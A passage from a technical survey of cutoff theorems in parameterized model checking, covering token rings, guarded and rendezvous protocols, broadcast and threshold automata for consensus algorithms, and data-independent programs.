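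The construction also works in reverse. Given a cutoff proof, take all the states of a large instance that the simulation pairs with a reachable state of a small instance. This set includes every initial state, and no step leads out of it, because the small instance can match each step by moving to another reachable state. The property holds throughout the set because it holds in every reachable state of the small instance. The set is therefore an inductive invariant, and finding a cutoff proof is essentially the same problem as finding an invariant that works at every size.

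This is consistent with the failure of first-order invariants for the tree protocol. Namjoshi's invariants can be any sets of states, so a particular logic may be unable to express them, or a solver may be unable to check them. Lotan and colleagues note that the completeness proof does not carry over to their restricted simulations.

Completeness does not make cutoffs easy to find. According to Namjoshi, finding a suitable simulation, proving that a proposed one is valid and deciding whether a protocol has a particular cutoff are all undecidable in general. A practical proof can also establish a larger cutoff than necessary. The tree protocol is correct, so 1 is a cutoff for it, but the deletion argument proves only a cutoff of 2 because it has to keep both the root and w.

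One response is to look for invariants of a simpler form. Namjoshi and Trefler (2016) study *compositional cutoffs*, which are small instances whose process-by-process verification yields an invariant for the whole family. For one class of networks with shared memory, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether such a proof works at every size. Deciding whether the systems themselves are correct is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Both questions are undecidable for some systems in which a control process can treat its users differently by index number.

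## Token-passing networks

Finding a suitable simulation is undecidable in general, but for one kind of ring, a single simulation works for every template. The ring contains n copies of the template and one token, which moves in one direction and carries no data. Between token moves, processes take internal steps at their own speeds. Designers use such rings to prevent conflicts over a shared resource by allowing only the token holder to use the resource.

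E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved in 1995 that these rings have very small cutoffs, and published a fuller version in 2003. The cutoffs depend only on how many processes the property mentions and whether those processes are neighbours.

### Properties of a few processes

The theorem covers properties written in *indexed temporal logic*. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds from now on, F p means that p holds now or later, and p U q means that p holds until q does, and that q eventually does. An index says which process a statement is about. Jacobs and Bloem (2014), in *Parameterized Synthesis*, give two requirements for an arbiter, which decides which client may use a shared resource:

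- ∀i. G(rᵢ → F gᵢ): whenever client i makes a request, it eventually receives a grant.
- ∀i ≠ j. G ¬(gᵢ ∧ gⱼ): no two clients ever have a grant at the same time.

The quantifiers "for every process" and "for some process" must all come at the front of the formula, so the rest of the formula describes only the few processes they introduce. "Every process eventually rests" has this form, but "At some moment all processes rest together" does not, because it depends on the state of the whole ring at one moment. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, report that several logics with quantifiers in other places lead to undecidability, in one case even when the processes do not communicate.

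The logic also has to exclude the operator X, which means "at the next step", because it allows a formula to count. Suppose the processes do nothing except pass the token, and tokᵢ means that process i has it. Consider this property, with five X's:

∀i. G(tokᵢ → ¬XXXXX tokᵢ)

One property, written with five X ("next step") operators, requires that the token is never back at the same process exactly five steps later. It holds in rings of two, three and four processes, because five is not a multiple of any of those numbers, but it fails in a ring of five. For any prime p, the same kind of property with p operators first fails in a ring of p processes. So if properties may use X, no single cutoff works for all properties of one process.

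Without the next-step operator X, a formula cannot express how many times a state repeats before something changes. This restriction matters little in practice, because X refers to the next step of any process in the ring, and a designer usually cannot control which process takes that step.

### The cutoffs and their proof

The theorem assumes *fair token passing*, which means that a process that receives the token always passes it on eventually. Jacobs and Bloem list the cutoffs as follows, where φ is any formula without X about the processes in brackets:

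| Property | Processes it concerns | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| ∀i. φ(i) | Any one process | 2 |
| ∀i. φ(i, i+1) | Any process and the next one | 3 |
| ∀i ≠ j. φ(i, j) | Any two processes | 4 |
| ∀i ≠ j. φ(i, i+1, j) | Two neighbours and any third process | 5 |

The cutoffs do not grow with the size of the template or the length of φ. Processes running the climbing template could measure the size of their instance because each process reacted to the states of others, but a process in a token ring can react only to the arrival of the token.

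To see why the cutoffs are so small, consider a property of two processes, i and j, in a ring of a hundred. The other 98 processes form two gaps, one on each side. The token enters a gap at one end and later leaves at the other. Processes in the gap cannot attach a message to the token, and i and j cannot infer the gap's size from the delay, because even a single process can keep the token for any number of steps. A gap of 97 processes therefore has the same effect on i and j as a gap of one. An empty gap is different because the token passes directly between i and j.

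Lipparini (2019), in *Decision Techniques for Parameterized Verification*, turns this into a relation between the states of a large ring and those of a small one. Two states form a pair if the observed processes are in the same local states and the token is in the same place, meaning with the same observed process or in the same gap. The rings can then match each other's steps:

- If an observed process takes an internal step, its counterpart takes the same step.
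- If an observed process sends the token into a gap, its counterpart does too. The receiving process may first need some internal steps to get ready, but these are invisible to the property.
- If something happens inside a gap, the other ring can stand still.
- If the token leaves a gap, the processes in the corresponding gap pass it along until it comes out. Fair token passing ensures that they can do this in finitely many steps.

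The matching between the two rings works in both directions, whereas the size-reducing simulations of Lotan and colleagues carry failures only from larger instances to smaller ones. The two rings therefore satisfy the same formulas about the observed processes, so the theorem covers liveness as well as safety. It also covers *branching* properties, which can concern whether some run is possible from a given state as well as what happens on every run.

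The cutoffs follow from the possible arrangements of gaps. With one observed process, all the others form a single gap, and replacing that gap with one process gives a ring of two. With two observed neighbours, one gap is empty and the other shrinks to one process, which gives a ring of three. For any two processes i and j, j may be directly after i, directly before i, or neither. A ring of four contains all three arrangements, but a ring of three contains only the first two. The cutoff of 4 cannot be lowered, because the property "of any two processes, one always hands the token directly to the other" holds in rings of two and three and fails in every larger ring.

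For properties of any two processes, the ring of three is redundant. One of its gaps is empty and the other contains one process. The ring of four has an equivalent arrangement, in which one gap is empty and the other contains two processes. The ring of two must still be checked separately because both of its gaps are empty.

If a property begins with "for every" k times, at most k gaps separate the observed processes, and Aminof and colleagues prove that 2k is a cutoff. They also correct an earlier claim by Khalimov, Jacobs and Bloem that 2k works when a formula mixes "for every" with "for some". Their counterexample is the property that there are two processes such that every other process is next to at least one of them. Each of the two covers itself and its two neighbours, so the property can hold in a ring of six but not in a ring of seven. The formula has three quantifiers, so 2k is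 6, which is too small to be a cutoff. Mixed formulas still have a cutoff for each k, but it can be larger than 2k.

### Mutual exclusion in every ring

The following template uses the token to control access to a critical section:

| Local state | Has the token | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|
| Resting | No | Start waiting, or receive the token and go to Passing |
| Waiting | No | Receive the token and go to Critical |
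| Critical | Yes | Leave the critical section and go to Passing |
| Passing | Yes | Send the token and go to Resting |

At the start, one process is in Passing and all the others are in Resting. Token passing is fair because a process that receives the token takes at most one internal step before it is ready to send it.

Mutual exclusion is a property of any two processes, so its cutoff is 4. In a ring of n processes, any process can hold the token, and for each choice of holder, every process can be in two states. All these combinations are reachable, so the ring has n × 2ⁿ global states. Rings of two, three and four processes have 8, 24 and 64 states. A model checker can search these 96 states and find none in which two processes are in Critical. By the theorem, mutual exclusion then holds in every ring, including a ring of a hundred processes, which has more than 10³² states.

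The requirement that every waiting process eventually enters the critical section is about one process, so checking a ring of two is enough. If one process is waiting, the other has the token and is in Critical or Passing. It takes at most one step to leave the critical section and one to send the token, so the waiting process enters within two steps.

In larger rings the wait can be much longer, and the theorem guarantees only that it ends. A real-time system may need a limit on the wait. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) derives cutoffs for token-passing systems, restricted to runs in which every process receives the token at least once in any period of b steps.

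The method can also handle processes that keep working after they give up the token. Lipparini applies it to Milner's scheduler, in which a process needs the token to start a task but passes it on before doing the work. Several processes can therefore work at once, and the token may return to a process that has not finished. The requirement is that no process starts a new task before completing its last one. Since this requirement again concerns one process, checking a ring of two is enough.

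For the mutual exclusion template, a person could easily find the invariant that only the token holder is ever in Critical. The theorem is more useful when the template is complicated or when a computer designs it. *Parameterized Verification and Synthesis* (Jacobs, 2019) describes a program that searched for an arbiter template meeting the two requirements above in a ring of four. It found one in about ten seconds, and the cutoff theorem guarantees that the template works in larger rings too. Other systems have been correct with a few participants but had errors with more. Jacobs gives the example of cache coherence protocols, which keep copies of the same data consistent.

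This kind of design problem remains undecidable even with the cutoff. Jacobs and Bloem prove that no algorithm can determine, for every set of requirements, whether a suitable template exists, even for a ring of two. Their search tries larger and larger templates, so it may run forever if no suitable one exists.

### Processes with unlimited memory

The proof never uses the number of local states in the template. Aminof and colleagues define templates as finite, but they list "Processes can be infinite-state" among several changes under which their cutoff theorems still hold. Jacobs and Bloem state the ring theorem for implementations that may have infinitely many states.

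The template can therefore be a program with unbounded counters or a neural controller, as long as it communicates only through the token and always passes the token on. Extra memory does not help a process work out the size of the ring. Even if the process counts its own steps while the token is away, any count is possible in every ring with at least two processes.

The small rings still need checking, and no algorithm can do this for every such template, because a single process with unlimited memory can simulate any Turing machine.

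### Other network shapes

In many networks, a process can send the token to any of several neighbours. In 2004, Edmund Clarke, Muralidhar Talupur, Tayssir Touili and Helmut Veith extended the cutoff results to networks of any shape, for properties that describe single runs and do not use X. Aminof and colleagues explain that the proof depends only on which observed processes can pass the token to each other directly and which can do so through unobserved processes. There are finitely many such patterns for k observed processes, and networks of at most 2k processes can represent them all.

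Every family of networks therefore has a cutoff for each k, but finding it requires knowing which patterns occur in the family. Aminof and colleagues construct a family for which no algorithm can decide all properties of this kind, and so none can compute the cutoff from k. An algorithm can list the networks in this family, and every process runs the same fixed template, so the difficulty comes entirely from the shapes of the networks.

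Branching properties cause a further problem. In a one-way ring the token can go to only one place, but in a general network a formula can describe what would be possible after each choice of route, and then after the next choice. With enough nesting of this kind, whether a formula holds can depend on the size of the network. Clarke and colleagues found a family of networks and a template for which, given any number c, some property of two processes holds in exactly the networks with at most c processes, so no single cutoff works for all such properties. Aminof and colleagues proved that a cutoff exists if the nesting depth is limited to a fixed number.

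For some regular shapes, the cutoff is easy to compute and does not depend on the nesting depth. Aminof and colleagues give these values for properties that begin with "for every" k times:

| Network | Cutoff | Cutoff for mutual exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 2k | 4 |
| Two-way ring | 2k | 4 |
| Clique, where every process can send to every other | k + 1 | 3 |
| Star, where all communication goes through a central process | k + 1 | 3 |

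The cutoff for cliques is lower because the unobserved processes do not form separate gaps. The token can go from any unobserved process to any observed one, so one process can replace all the unobserved ones.

These values apply only if we ignore runs in which some process stops receiving the token. In a one-way ring, fair token passing rules out such runs. In a clique, two processes could pass the token back and forth forever while a third waits, even though neither keeps it. A proof that every waiting process eventually enters the critical section therefore needs an extra assumption about where the token goes.

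### Choosing the token's value or direction

The cutoffs disappear if processes can freely choose even a one-bit value for the token to carry. Limiting how often the value changes can restore a cutoff. In 2004, Emerson and Vineet Kahlon studied rings in which the token's message can change only a bounded number of times. A control process in such a ring cannot keep sending new instructions, so it cannot run a simulation of unlimited length. Aminof and colleagues point out that Emerson and Kahlon's results are narrower than the original theorem. They cover properties of two processes in one-way rings and of one process in two-way rings, the templates must be deterministic, and the cutoffs depend on template size.

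A token without a value can still carry information if processes control its direction. Aminof and colleagues show this with a two-way ring that simulates a two-counter machine. The ring stores the counters as in Namjoshi's construction, but the control process sends each command in two stages:

1. It sends the token clockwise around the ring several times. Each process counts the visits, and the total identifies the command, such as "add one to the first counter".
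2. It sends the token anticlockwise, which tells the processes to carry out the command. The first process that can do so changes its bit and sends the token back the way it came. If no process can, the token goes all the way around and reaches the control process from the other side.

The control process detects whether the command succeeded from the side on which the token returns. A test for zero works the same way, except that a process whose bit is up sends the token back without changing the bit. Whether some ring ever reaches "halt" is therefore undecidable. Never reaching "halt" is a safety property of one process, the simplest kind of property in the original theorem.

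In this construction, processes choose both where to send the token and from which side to accept it. Verification is also undecidable for some families of networks when processes control only one of these choices, although the proof uses properties that concern nine processes.

Aminof and colleagues show that their cutoffs still hold if a process can see which direction the token came from or went, provided it cannot block any direction. The token may also carry a value, provided a process with the token can always go on to send any possible value, and a process without it can always go on to receive any possible value. Simulating a counter machine would require restricting the token to one particular message, which a template that meets these conditions cannot do.

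Aminof and Rubin later extended decidability to networks with several tokens, each with several possible values, under two conditions on the template, one of which is the fairness assumption from Emerson and Namjoshi's original theorem.

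## Systems of interchangeable processes

In a token ring, each process has a position because the token visits the processes in a fixed order. In many other systems, such as threads that share a lock or sensors that listen to the same radio channel, the processes have no positions. Each can interact with any of the others, and exchanging two of them makes no difference. This full symmetry greatly reduces the number of states to check in each instance, but it does not by itself give a cutoff.

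### Counting processes instead of naming them

When processes are interchangeable, the number of processes in each local state is enough to describe the global state. If two processes are waiting, for example, it doesn't matter which two. Jaber and colleagues represent states this way and point out that it loses no precision.

If each process has five local states, n processes have 5ⁿ global states but only (n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4)/24 combinations of counts. Twenty processes have 10,626 combinations instead of about 95 trillion global states, and a hundred processes have about 4.6 million combinations. Symmetry also reduces the number of properties to check. As *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* notes, a property of two processes holds for every pair exactly when it holds for processes 1 and 2.

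But there are still infinitely many instances. Larger ones can reach counts that smaller ones cannot, and those counts may affect how the template behaves. For example, the processes in the climbing template are fully interchangeable, but its fault can occur only with at least five of them. Whether a useful cutoff exists depends on which facts about the counts can affect a step.

### Guards and the copying argument

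In 2000, Emerson and Kahlon introduced *guarded protocols*, in which guards on the states of other processes determine whether a process can take a step. A *disjunctive* guard requires at least one other process to be in a given set of local states, and a *conjunctive* guard requires all the others to be in it. A disjunctive guard can therefore test whether a state is occupied, and a conjunctive guard can test whether it is empty. Templates that use both kinds can simulate counter machines, so the cutoff theorems cover templates that use only one kind.

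For disjunctive guards, the proof works by copying moves. Suppose a large instance has a run that violates a property of k processes. A smaller instance can reproduce the violation with the following processes:

- k processes make the same moves as the ones the property concerns.
- For each local state that any process visits in the large run, one helper copies the moves of the first process to get there and then stays.
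- One more process copies a process that keeps moving forever, in case all the others stop.

Every guard that holds in the large run also holds in the small one, because a helper occupies each state that the large run has visited so far. One helper per state is enough, since it can enable any number of steps by other processes. If the template has b local states, at most b helpers are needed, which gives a cutoff of b + k + 1. Conversely, a violation in a small instance also occurs in every larger one, because the extra processes can stay in their initial state and cannot make a disjunctive guard false.

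Under fair scheduling, a helper cannot stay in one state forever, so other processes have to take over from it. This raises the cutoff to 2b + k − 1.

With conjunctive guards, the proof can delete processes instead. A guard that restricts all the other processes is easier to satisfy when there are fewer of them, so the proof needs to keep only the k processes that the property concerns and one more that moves forever. The cutoff is therefore k + 1, regardless of the template's size. Extra processes can again stay in the initial state, because Emerson and Kahlon require every conjunctive guard to allow that state.

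Deadlocks need separate cutoffs, because deleting a process may unblock others. To preserve a deadlock of a whole conjunctive system, the smaller instance may need two processes in each local state except the initial one, or 2(b − 1) processes in total. A process cannot block itself, so a second process in the same state may be needed to block the first. The initial state is excluded because processes in it cannot block others.

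### Cutoffs that depend on the number of guards

In *Analyzing Guarded Protocols*, Swen Jacobs and Mouhammad Sakr prove smaller cutoffs by leaving out unnecessary helpers. A template may have many local states that no guard mentions, and a helper in such a state does not affect the other processes. For disjunctive guards, one helper for each distinct guard is enough, placed in a state that satisfies that guard.

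The table compares their cutoffs with earlier ones by Emerson and Kahlon and by Außerlechner and colleagues. Here b is the number of local states and g is the number of different guards.

| Guards | What to check | Cutoff from b | Cutoff from g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | Property of k processes | b + k + 1 | g + k + 1 |
| Disjunctive | Property of k processes, fair scheduling | 2b + k − 1 | b + g + k |
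| Disjunctive | Whether a process can get stuck forever, fair scheduling | 2b − 1 | b + g |
| Conjunctive | Property of k processes, with or without fair scheduling | k + 1 | No improvement |
| Conjunctive | Whether a process can get stuck forever, fair scheduling | 2b − 2 | 2g + 1 |

The last row applies only if each guard excludes a single state and every process that keeps moving keeps returning to its initial state. For the climbing template, which has five states and four guards, the new formula lowers the cutoff from 7 to 6.

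These bounds apply, for example, to a protocol for shared data in which each process is idle, waiting to read, reading, waiting to write, or writing. A process can start reading only if no other process is writing, and can start writing only if no other process is reading or writing. The property that no process ever writes while another reads or writes involves two processes, so checking a system of three is enough to prove it for any number of processes.

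Jacobs and Sakr rule out a deadlock of the whole system before checking whether every waiting process eventually gets its turn. Processes in three of the five states can always move on, and no guard mentions the other two states. Their formula starts at 10 and subtracts two processes for each of these states, which gives a cutoff of 10 − 6 − 4 = 0. The template alone therefore shows that the whole system can never deadlock.

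But a single process can get stuck. The check for this has a cutoff of 5, and it finds a run in which a writer waits forever while the others take turns reading, so that at least one is always reading. Jacobs and Sakr repair the protocol by stopping idle processes from queuing to read while a writer waits. The repair adds a guard, which raises the cutoff for this check to 7.

The guard on writing excludes two states, so this protocol does not meet the condition in the last row of the table. Jacobs and Sakr show that the bound still applies because of how the protocol's cycles are arranged. For conjunctive templates in general, any cutoff for detecting a stuck process must grow at least quadratically with the number of states, and no formula based only on the number of guards can give such a cutoff.

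Their proof uses a template in which one process stays blocked only if others keep circulating through several cycles, so that every exit is always closed by some process. With two processes per cycle, keeping one process blocked takes nine processes for four cycles and 13 for six. Lengthening a shared part of the template increases the number needed per cycle to three, which raises the total from 13 to 19 without adding any guards.

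The theorems for properties of k processes do not cover properties of all processes at once, such as whether they can all be in a given target state at the same moment. For disjunctive systems, Jacobs and Sakr prove that b is a cutoff. In the smaller instance, one process moves into each state that the large run visits, and the processes later leave for the target state in the same order as in the large run.

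A cutoff does not always give the fastest check. For disjunctive guards, *Parameterized model checking of rendezvous systems* (Aminof, Kotek and colleagues, 2017) compares checking an instance at the cutoff with building one automaton that represents a process's behaviour in instances of every size. Leaving aside any control process, if each process has b local states, the instance at the cutoff can have b^(b+2) global states, while the automaton's size grows as 2ᵇ. With ten local states, b^(b+2) is a trillion and 2ᵇ is about a thousand. The copying argument suggests why the automaton can be so small. Once a helper can stay in every visited state, only the set of visited states matters, and b states have only 2ᵇ subsets.

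### Processes that meet in pairs

In a *rendezvous*, two processes change state together, as when a client passes a request to a server. *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* (German and Sistla, 1992) studies systems in which each step is either a rendezvous between any two processes or an internal step of one. A rendezvous requires certain states to be occupied, but no step can require a state to be empty.

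German and Sistla gave algorithms for checking properties of a single process in instances of every size. If all the processes are identical, the running time is polynomial in the size of the template. If there is also one control process with its own program, the time is doubly exponential.

This difference arises largely because, when all processes are identical, a second group can repeat the entire run of the first. So if one process can reach some local state, any number of processes can reach it together in a large enough instance. An algorithm can then work out which local states are reachable without tracking how many processes each one needs. A control process cannot be copied, so two groups would have to share it, and the exact numbers of processes matter again.

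Aminof, Kotek and colleagues show that, despite these algorithms, rendezvous systems do not always have a cutoff that works for a whole class of properties, even when every process can meet every other. For example, suppose a control process switches between "on" and "off" whenever another process contacts it, and each of the others can do this only once. For any number c, a formula without the next-step operator can express that the control process never switches c times. This property holds with fewer than c other processes and fails with c or more, so no single number is a cutoff for all such properties, even though the other processes are fully symmetric.

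### Whether a protocol has a cutoff

Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, study how to decide whether a given protocol has a cutoff. The processes start in an initial state, and the goal is for all of them to reach a final state. The protocol has a cutoff B if, for every n ≥ B, some run of n processes achieves this. Instances with fewer than B processes may fail.

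Under this definition, some protocols have no cutoff. Suppose the only possible step is for two processes in the initial state to meet and both move to the final state. An even number of processes can all reach the final state, but with an odd number, at least one always stays in the initial state.

Horn and Sangnier proved that an algorithm can decide whether a protocol has a cutoff. How difficult this is to decide depends on whether the protocol has a leader, a single process with its own program, and on whether rendezvous are symmetric, meaning the two participants can always swap roles.

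| | General rendezvous | Symmetric rendezvous |
|---|---|---|
| With a leader | Decidable, but the running time outgrows every fixed tower of exponentials | Polynomial memory |
| Without a leader | Exponential memory | In NP |

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The hardest case is decidable but has been proved hard. The other entries are upper limits that better algorithms could lower.

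The hardness proof uses *Petri nets*, a model in which tokens lie in places and each transition removes some tokens and adds others. The proof represents places by local states and tokens by processes. A transition can create tokens, but the number of processes in an instance is fixed, so Horn and Sangnier's leader begins by moving some processes into a reserve. It creates a token by moving a process from the reserve to the right local state, and removes one by sending its process to the final state. Processes that the simulation does not need go straight from the initial state to the final one.

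If the Petri net can reach its target by creating N tokens along the way, all instances with at least N + 1 processes can finish. If the net cannot reach the target, no cutoff exists. Deciding whether a cutoff exists is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a Petri net can reach a given arrangement of tokens.

### Shared counters

A November 2026 result again shows how much depends on whether one process can take on a special role. Roupin (2026), in *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters*, studies identical processes that share several counters, all starting at zero. A process can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 if the counter is positive, or test whether it is zero. Roupin asks whether a process can reach a given final state in at least one instance.

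In general this is undecidable. A process running alone could simulate a two-counter machine, but other processes can change its counters. Roupin's proof therefore has all m participating processes simulate the same machine together, using extra counters to force them to agree on each instruction before any of them moves on. A counter that should hold v then holds m × v, which is zero exactly when v is.

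Without zero tests, the question can be answered in polynomial time, again by copying processes. Suppose a process can increase some counter without first decreasing any. Enough extra copies of that process can raise the counter as high as any run might need, so the algorithm can treat all later steps on that counter as possible. Given that, it looks for another counter that a process can increase. With k counters, this takes at most k rounds.

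For a single process running alone, the same question without zero tests is complete for exponential space, so it is far harder. Allowing any number of processes makes verification easier here because a run can include as many helper processes as it needs. Roupin points out that this advantage depends on the counters starting at zero. If a counter could start at 1, the first process to subtract from it would be the only one to do so. That process could then act as a leader, which would make the question harder again.

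### How fast cutoffs grow

In most of the cases above, the cutoffs for guarded protocols grow at most linearly with the size of the template. Broadcasts can make cutoffs grow much faster.

In the template of Jaber and colleagues with cycles of three and five states, reaching the error takes 16 processes. An opening broadcast puts processes at the start of both cycles, each later broadcast moves them one place along, and the error requires a process at the last position of each cycle. If we number the positions from 0, the number of moves must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, and the smallest such number is 14. The opening broadcast and a final one that triggers the error bring the total to 16 broadcasts, each sent by a different process. Cycles of 11 and 13 states would need 144 processes.

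Cutoffs can grow much faster than this. Jaber and colleagues cite a proof that the time needed to check safety for broadcast protocols is *non-primitive recursive* in the size of the template. A primitive recursive function is one that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Exponentials and towers of exponentials of any height are primitive recursive, and a non-primitive recursive bound eventually outgrows all of them. The cutoffs must grow this fast too, because if a primitive recursive formula gave a cutoff for every template, checking all the instances up to that size would decide safety in primitive recursive time.

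The algorithm that decides safety for these protocols searches backward from the fault:

1. Start with the smallest faulty states, such as one process in the error state. Any state with at least as many processes in every local state is faulty too.
2. Find the smallest states from which one step leads to a state already on the list, and add them.
3. Repeat until every new state is at least as large, in every count, as one already on the list.
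4. Check whether the list contains a state in which all the processes are in their initial local state.

This works because adding processes never prevents a broadcast, so any step possible from a smaller state is also possible from a larger one. The search must stop because every infinite sequence of count vectors contains one that is at least as large, in every count, as some earlier one. If the protocol is faulty, the search gives the smallest failing size. For the climbing template, the search would end with five processes on level 0.

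Conjunctive guards can break this argument, because an extra process in the wrong state can prevent a step. Jaber and colleagues therefore require, roughly, that whenever the processes that start a transition all move into a set of states that some guard allows, all the other processes also move into that set or can get there by themselves. Extra processes then cannot make the guard false.

They also explain why the cutoffs in their seven applications were so small. In one application, smoke detectors choose at most two detectors to call the fire department, and it is an error for three to report. To become a reporter, a detector doesn't need any other detector to be in a particular state. If a large instance had a run in which three detectors reported, those three could still report after we deleted all the others. The cutoff is therefore 3.

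### Agreement among faulty processes

Processes that have to agree on a value despite failures count the messages they receive and act when they have enough. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (Konnov, Lazić and colleagues, 2023) describes algorithms for n processes of which at most t are faulty. Some faulty processes only crash, while *Byzantine* ones can behave in any way, including sending different messages to different processes. A typical algorithm waits for t + 1 or n − t messages and requires n > 3t.

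The number of messages needed grows with n and t, so deleting a process changes the guards as well as the state. Some of these algorithms still have cutoffs. Marić, Sprenger and Basin proved them for consensus algorithms in 2017, and Jaber and colleagues list consensus protocols among the classes of distributed systems that have them. Another approach leaves the number of processes unlimited and bounds the length of a failing run.

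The model for this approach is the *threshold automaton*, a template whose guards compare the number of messages sent with an expression such as n − t. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Eichler and Jacobs, 2026) uses a simple voting algorithm, weak consensus, as an example. Each process sends its value, 0 or 1, to all the others. A process accepts a value if it receives at least n − t votes for it, and otherwise remains undecided. The safety property is that no two honest processes accept different values.

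The automaton describes only the honest processes. If f processes are actually faulty, they can add up to f votes for either value, so an honest process may accept a value once n − t − f honest processes have voted for it. For weak consensus, we can prove safety directly. Accepting both values would require at least 2(n − t − f) honest votes, but there are only n − f honest processes and each votes once. Then n ≤ 2t + f, and since f ≤ t, we get n ≤ 3t. The algorithm assumes n > 3t, so this is impossible.

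Larger algorithms need an automatic method. The one that Eichler and Jacobs build on relies on the number of messages sent never decreasing. A guard that requires at least some number of messages therefore stays true once it becomes true, and a guard that requires fewer than some number stays false once it becomes false. If the automaton has k different guards, their truth values can change at most k times in a run, so the run divides into at most k + 1 stretches, and the permitted steps stay the same within each stretch.

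A formula can describe everything that may happen in each stretch, with n, t and f as unknown whole numbers. A solver then searches for values that allow a failure, which covers instances of every size at once. This reachability problem is NP-complete. The bound on the number of stretches depends on the automaton and not on n, so it has the same role as a cutoff, even though a stretch can contain any number of steps.

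### Short runs in synchronous algorithms

In a synchronous algorithm, all processes take each step together. Konnov and colleagues use FloodMin to illustrate the bound on run length for these algorithms. In FloodMin, each process repeatedly broadcasts its value and adopts the smallest value it receives. The processes do this for t + 1 rounds so that, with at most t crashes, at least one round has no crash and they can reach agreement.

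Suppose one process has the value 0, all the others have 1, and f processes crash in total. In a long run, the process with 0 passes it to one other process and then crashes. That process does the same, and so on. The last of the f processes to crash passes the 0 to a process that survives, which then passes it to all the other survivors. This takes f + 1 steps, but a two-step run can reach the same final state. In the first step, the process with 0 passes it to the other f − 1 processes that will crash. In the second, they pass it to all the survivors and crash together.

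If every reachable state of an algorithm can be reached within a fixed number of steps, whatever the values of n, t and f, then checking runs up to that length is enough to prove safety. Konnov and colleagues report bounds between 1 and 8 steps for synchronous algorithms from the literature. Their tool uses a solver to test candidate bounds one after another. The search can run forever, because some synchronous threshold automata have no such bound, and verifying them is undecidable in general.

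### Modules and unlimited rounds

Large agreement algorithms often use smaller ones as building blocks. Eichler and Jacobs verify a building block on its own, then replace it in the larger model with a single step that all processes take together. They applied this to king consensus, which uses graded consensus, which in turn uses weak consensus. Replacing the building blocks with single steps reduced the threshold automaton for king consensus from 13 local states to four, and the time to check it from 41 seconds to 0.03 seconds.

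The faster check is valid only if each replacement preserves the states the original could reach. Checking this one module at a time took 0.23 seconds for weak consensus, 2.5 for graded consensus and 0.67 for king consensus. Eichler and Jacobs still had to design the replacements by hand.

Adding joint steps to threshold automata makes safety undecidable in general. The proof reuses the simulation for broadcasts, which guesses whether a counter is zero. A wrong guess sends some processes to a sink state they can never leave, and a safety property normally cannot detect whether the sink is empty. But a joint step that requires n participants from outside the sink can happen only if every guess was correct, so the protocol can use this step to confirm the whole simulation.

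Eichler and Jacobs recover decidability for *layered* automata, in which each joint step moves all processes to a higher layer or to a final sink. With m layers, a run can contain at most m − 1 joint steps, so it is enough to check runs up to that bound, and the problem is again in NP. All the models with joint steps in their case study are layered, but the restriction excludes algorithms that can repeat their rounds without limit.

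*Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and Rubin, 2026) studies algorithms in which each process works through numbered rounds at its own speed, so a fast process can be any number of rounds ahead of a slow one. Because the round numbers have no limit, even a system with a fixed number of processes has infinitely many states. Verification is still decidable for a single system size, but not for all sizes at once.

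Their method turns the whole family into one system with finitely many counters, in four steps:

1. It stops recording which messages each process has received and keeps only the messages sent.
2. It stops recording which process is which, and counts how many are in each local state of each round.
3. It reorders steps so that no process enters a round below the highest one that any process has reached.
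4. It drops the counters for rounds that can no longer affect what happens. If a process can advance by at most b rounds at once, only b + 1 rounds are relevant at any time.

Symmetry makes the second step possible, but without the other three steps, infinitely many counters would remain. For the properties that Bertrand and colleagues consider, the final system is correct exactly when the original algorithm is correct at every size. These properties depend on how many processes visit each local state in each round, not on the order of the visits. They include agreement on a single value and the requirement that no round has two leaders.

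Since the original problem is undecidable, no model checker can solve every system this method produces. Bertrand and colleagues still used an existing one, nuXmv, to verify two consensus algorithms by Ben-Or, one by Bracha, and the leader election of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent across servers.

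## Programs that do not act on the content of their data

Even a single program can define an infinite family. For example, a mail relay should work for any message, and a memory should work for any stored word. The parameter is then the set of values the data can take, and a cutoff is a number of distinct values.

Such cutoffs exist for data-independent programs, which move values around without acting on their content. Lazić, Newcomb and Roscoe (2004), in *On model checking data-independent systems with arrays without reset*, allow such a program to test only whether two values are equal. The program cannot add values, compare their order or look for a particular one. Communication protocols are data-independent with respect to the messages they carry, and network protocols may be data-independent with respect to node names.

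### Renaming the values in a run

If we replace each value throughout a run of a data-independent program with a new one, using different new values for different old ones, every equality test gives the same result. The program takes the same branches, so the renamed sequence is also a possible run. As Lazić and colleagues observe, the program's visible behaviour can therefore depend on how many values are available, but not on which values they are.

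This renaming keeps different values different, so it doesn't make the set smaller. If the program has no equality tests, we can also give several old values the same new value. Merging them doesn't affect which steps the program takes, so a failure over a large set becomes a failure over a small one, provided the error is still detectable from the merged values.

If the program does test for equality, merging two values could change the steps it takes, but its limited memory still gives a cutoff. Suppose it has k variables for the data. When it reads a new value into one variable, the others hold at most k − 1 different values, so a set of k values always contains one that differs from all of them. A run over k values can therefore reproduce any run over a larger set step by step, by reusing values that no variable still holds. For example, a program with two variables that reads 17, 42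 and 99, each time overwriting the older value, would take the same steps if it read 0, 1 and 0, because the third value overwrites the first and the program never compares them. So k is a cutoff for properties of the program's control flow, such as whether it ever reaches an error branch.

### Wolper's coloured messages

Pierre Wolper used data independence in 1986 to check properties that temporal logic cannot otherwise express. The standard example is a buffer that must deliver every message exactly once, in order of arrival. Clarke, Francez and colleagues concluded in *Can message buffers be characterized in linear temporal logic?* that linear temporal logic cannot characterize buffers of unlimited capacity.

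Wolper's test uses three values: white, red and blue. The sender transmits any number of white messages, one red, any number of white, one blue, and then only white. The buffer passes if exactly one red message comes out, followed by exactly one blue. A model checker tries every position for the red and blue messages.

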